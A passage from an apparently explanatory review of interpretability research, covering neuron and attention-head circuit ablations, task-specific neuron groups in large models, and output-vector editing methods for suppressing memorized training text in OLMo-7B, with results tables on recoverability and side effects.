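Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent, but removing one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as that one. Neuron circuits were task-specific but recurred much less. The top 10% of neurons included at least 22,000 per example, but typically only about 1,000 of those belonged to the shared circuit. Ablating the shared circuit still usually did far more damage than ablating random neurons. The main exception was the recipient-finding task, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy, possibly because attention heads perform most of the known computation for that task in GPT-2 small.

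The "say a capital" neuron and the "Texas" group suggest how both findings about neurons could be true. Every question about a state capital needs a step that produces a capital, but only some involve Texas. A circuit built from neurons that recur across questions will keep the common steps and lose many of the details specific to each question. This would also explain why Yavuz's neurons worked on rephrased questions but had little effect on other chains. Sparse autoencoders didn't solve the problem in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them, since the autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

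Which neurons are identified as the circuit for a task such as addition also depends partly on the ranking method. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

Specificity also appears in much larger models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following divisions that neuroscientists have found in the human brain. For each task, they ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important to it and measured accuracy on every other task.

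| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All domains | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Comparing domains is a stricter control than removing random neurons, because every ablated group was important for some task. Some tasks in a domain are closely related, such as the same sum in digits and in words, which probably increases the effect within domains. Shared vocabulary could also increase it, but Han and colleagues found that the overlap between neurons carried information beyond prompt similarity. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

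Han and colleagues got similar results whether they replaced activations with values from an altered version of the problem, with averages or with zeros. This seems to conflict with the capital-city study, where zeroing and resampling disagreed completely. The selection of neurons probably explains the difference. Han and colleagues scored each neuron by

(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

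A neuron with the same activation on both versions scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. This method therefore excludes the constant neurons that Yavuz selected by zero ablation. The choice of replacement value may matter less once the experimenter has selected neurons for the information they carry about the input.

### Changing what a neuron adds

All of these experiments changed activations. A permanent edit to a neuron's output vector can, in principle, remove one of the neuron's effects and keep the others, which zeroing its activation cannot do.

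*REVS* (2024) used this idea to stop models from revealing sensitive text. It multiplies a neuron's output vector by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. It then lowers the unwanted token's score, converts the scores back into an output vector, and repeats the process until the token ranks low enough.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, calculate the change in a single step. Let v be the neuron's output vector, uₛ the output weights for the unwanted token s, and U the matrix of output weights for all tokens. The method asks for a change of δ in the score of s and no change in any other score. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so this is usually impossible, and the method takes the closest fit by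 least squares:

Δv = δ (U Uᵀ)⁻¹ uₛ

The three output units from the worked example show what this does. Their weights were (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. Suppose a neuron has the output vector (2, 0), so it raises A and C by 2 each when its activation is 1, and the experimenter wants to lower its score for C by 3. The formula gives Δv = (−1, −1) and a new vector of (1, −1). (The real method first centres the output weights, a step left out here.)

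| | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited output vector | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both interventions stop the neuron from promoting C. The edit keeps half of the neuron's effect on A but creates a new effect on B. It also changes C's score by only 2, which is two-thirds of the requested change.

In a language model this fraction, c, is much smaller. The fractions for all the tokens add up to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. OLMo-7B, the main test model, has 4,096 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so the average is about 8%. Hakimi and colleagues compensate by setting a target score 20 times as large as the original, with the opposite effect. If the neuron was promoting the token, this multiplies its contribution by 1 − 21c. At the average c of 0.08, the factor is about −0.7, so the neuron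 now opposes the token about 70% as strongly as it used to promote it. At c = 0.2, the factor is −3.2.

### Results on memorized text

Hakimi and colleagues first looked for passages that OLMo-7B reproduces from its training data. They found 6,831 candidates, but the model reproduced only 634 of them closely when it generated the text by itself. For each passage, they chose neurons that contributed to a particular word and edited their output vectors. The stronger version of the method compares several positions in the passage and chooses those where an edit should suppress the text most relative to the size of the edit.

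They then generated 21 continuations with different sampling settings. A passage counted as recoverable if any of the 21 came close to the original.

| Intervention on OLMo-7B | Passages still recoverable | Average vector updates per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Edit random neurons | 100% | 5 |
| Edit at one position | 64% | 3 |
| Edit at several positions, at most 5 updates | 24% | 5 |
| Zero the output vectors chosen for that edit | 72% | 5 |
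| Edit at several positions, at most 20 updates | 2% | 19 |
| REVS | 32% | 376 |

Editing the neurons therefore worked far better than zeroing the same ones. This may be because editing preserves the neurons' other functions, or because it usually makes them lower the unwanted word's score, while zeroing only stops them from raising it. A comparison with an edit that brings the word's score exactly to zero would separate the two explanations.

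The side effects suggest that the reversal matters. Hakimi and colleagues tested other contexts in which the suppressed words were the right answer and the original model had predicted them correctly. Damage in these contexts was 19% with up to five updates and 53% with up to 20, compared with 4% for REVS. Accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed after a single request, so those benchmarks would not have revealed this damage. The smallest edits to output units in the digit classifiers also had effects well beyond the mistake they corrected.

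The damage grew as edits accumulated. After 50 requests with up to five updates each, perplexity on ordinary text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 requests it had risen by 53 on average, ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the requests. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1, but it left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for the edits described above.

The advantage over REVS did not hold on the three other models tested, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable. Hakimi and colleagues developed their method partly on 240 of the 634 OLMo-7B passages and did not tune REVS systematically for each model. As with the methods developed on TinyMem, settings that work on one model may not work on another.

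At least 84% of the new method's updates were in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, compared with 48% for REVS. Edits this late leave few layers to compensate through self-repair, but they also leave most of the earlier computation unchanged, much as an output-unit edit does. Hakimi and colleagues therefore claim only to suppress the passages, not to remove the underlying information. They did not test whether further training brings the passages back. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
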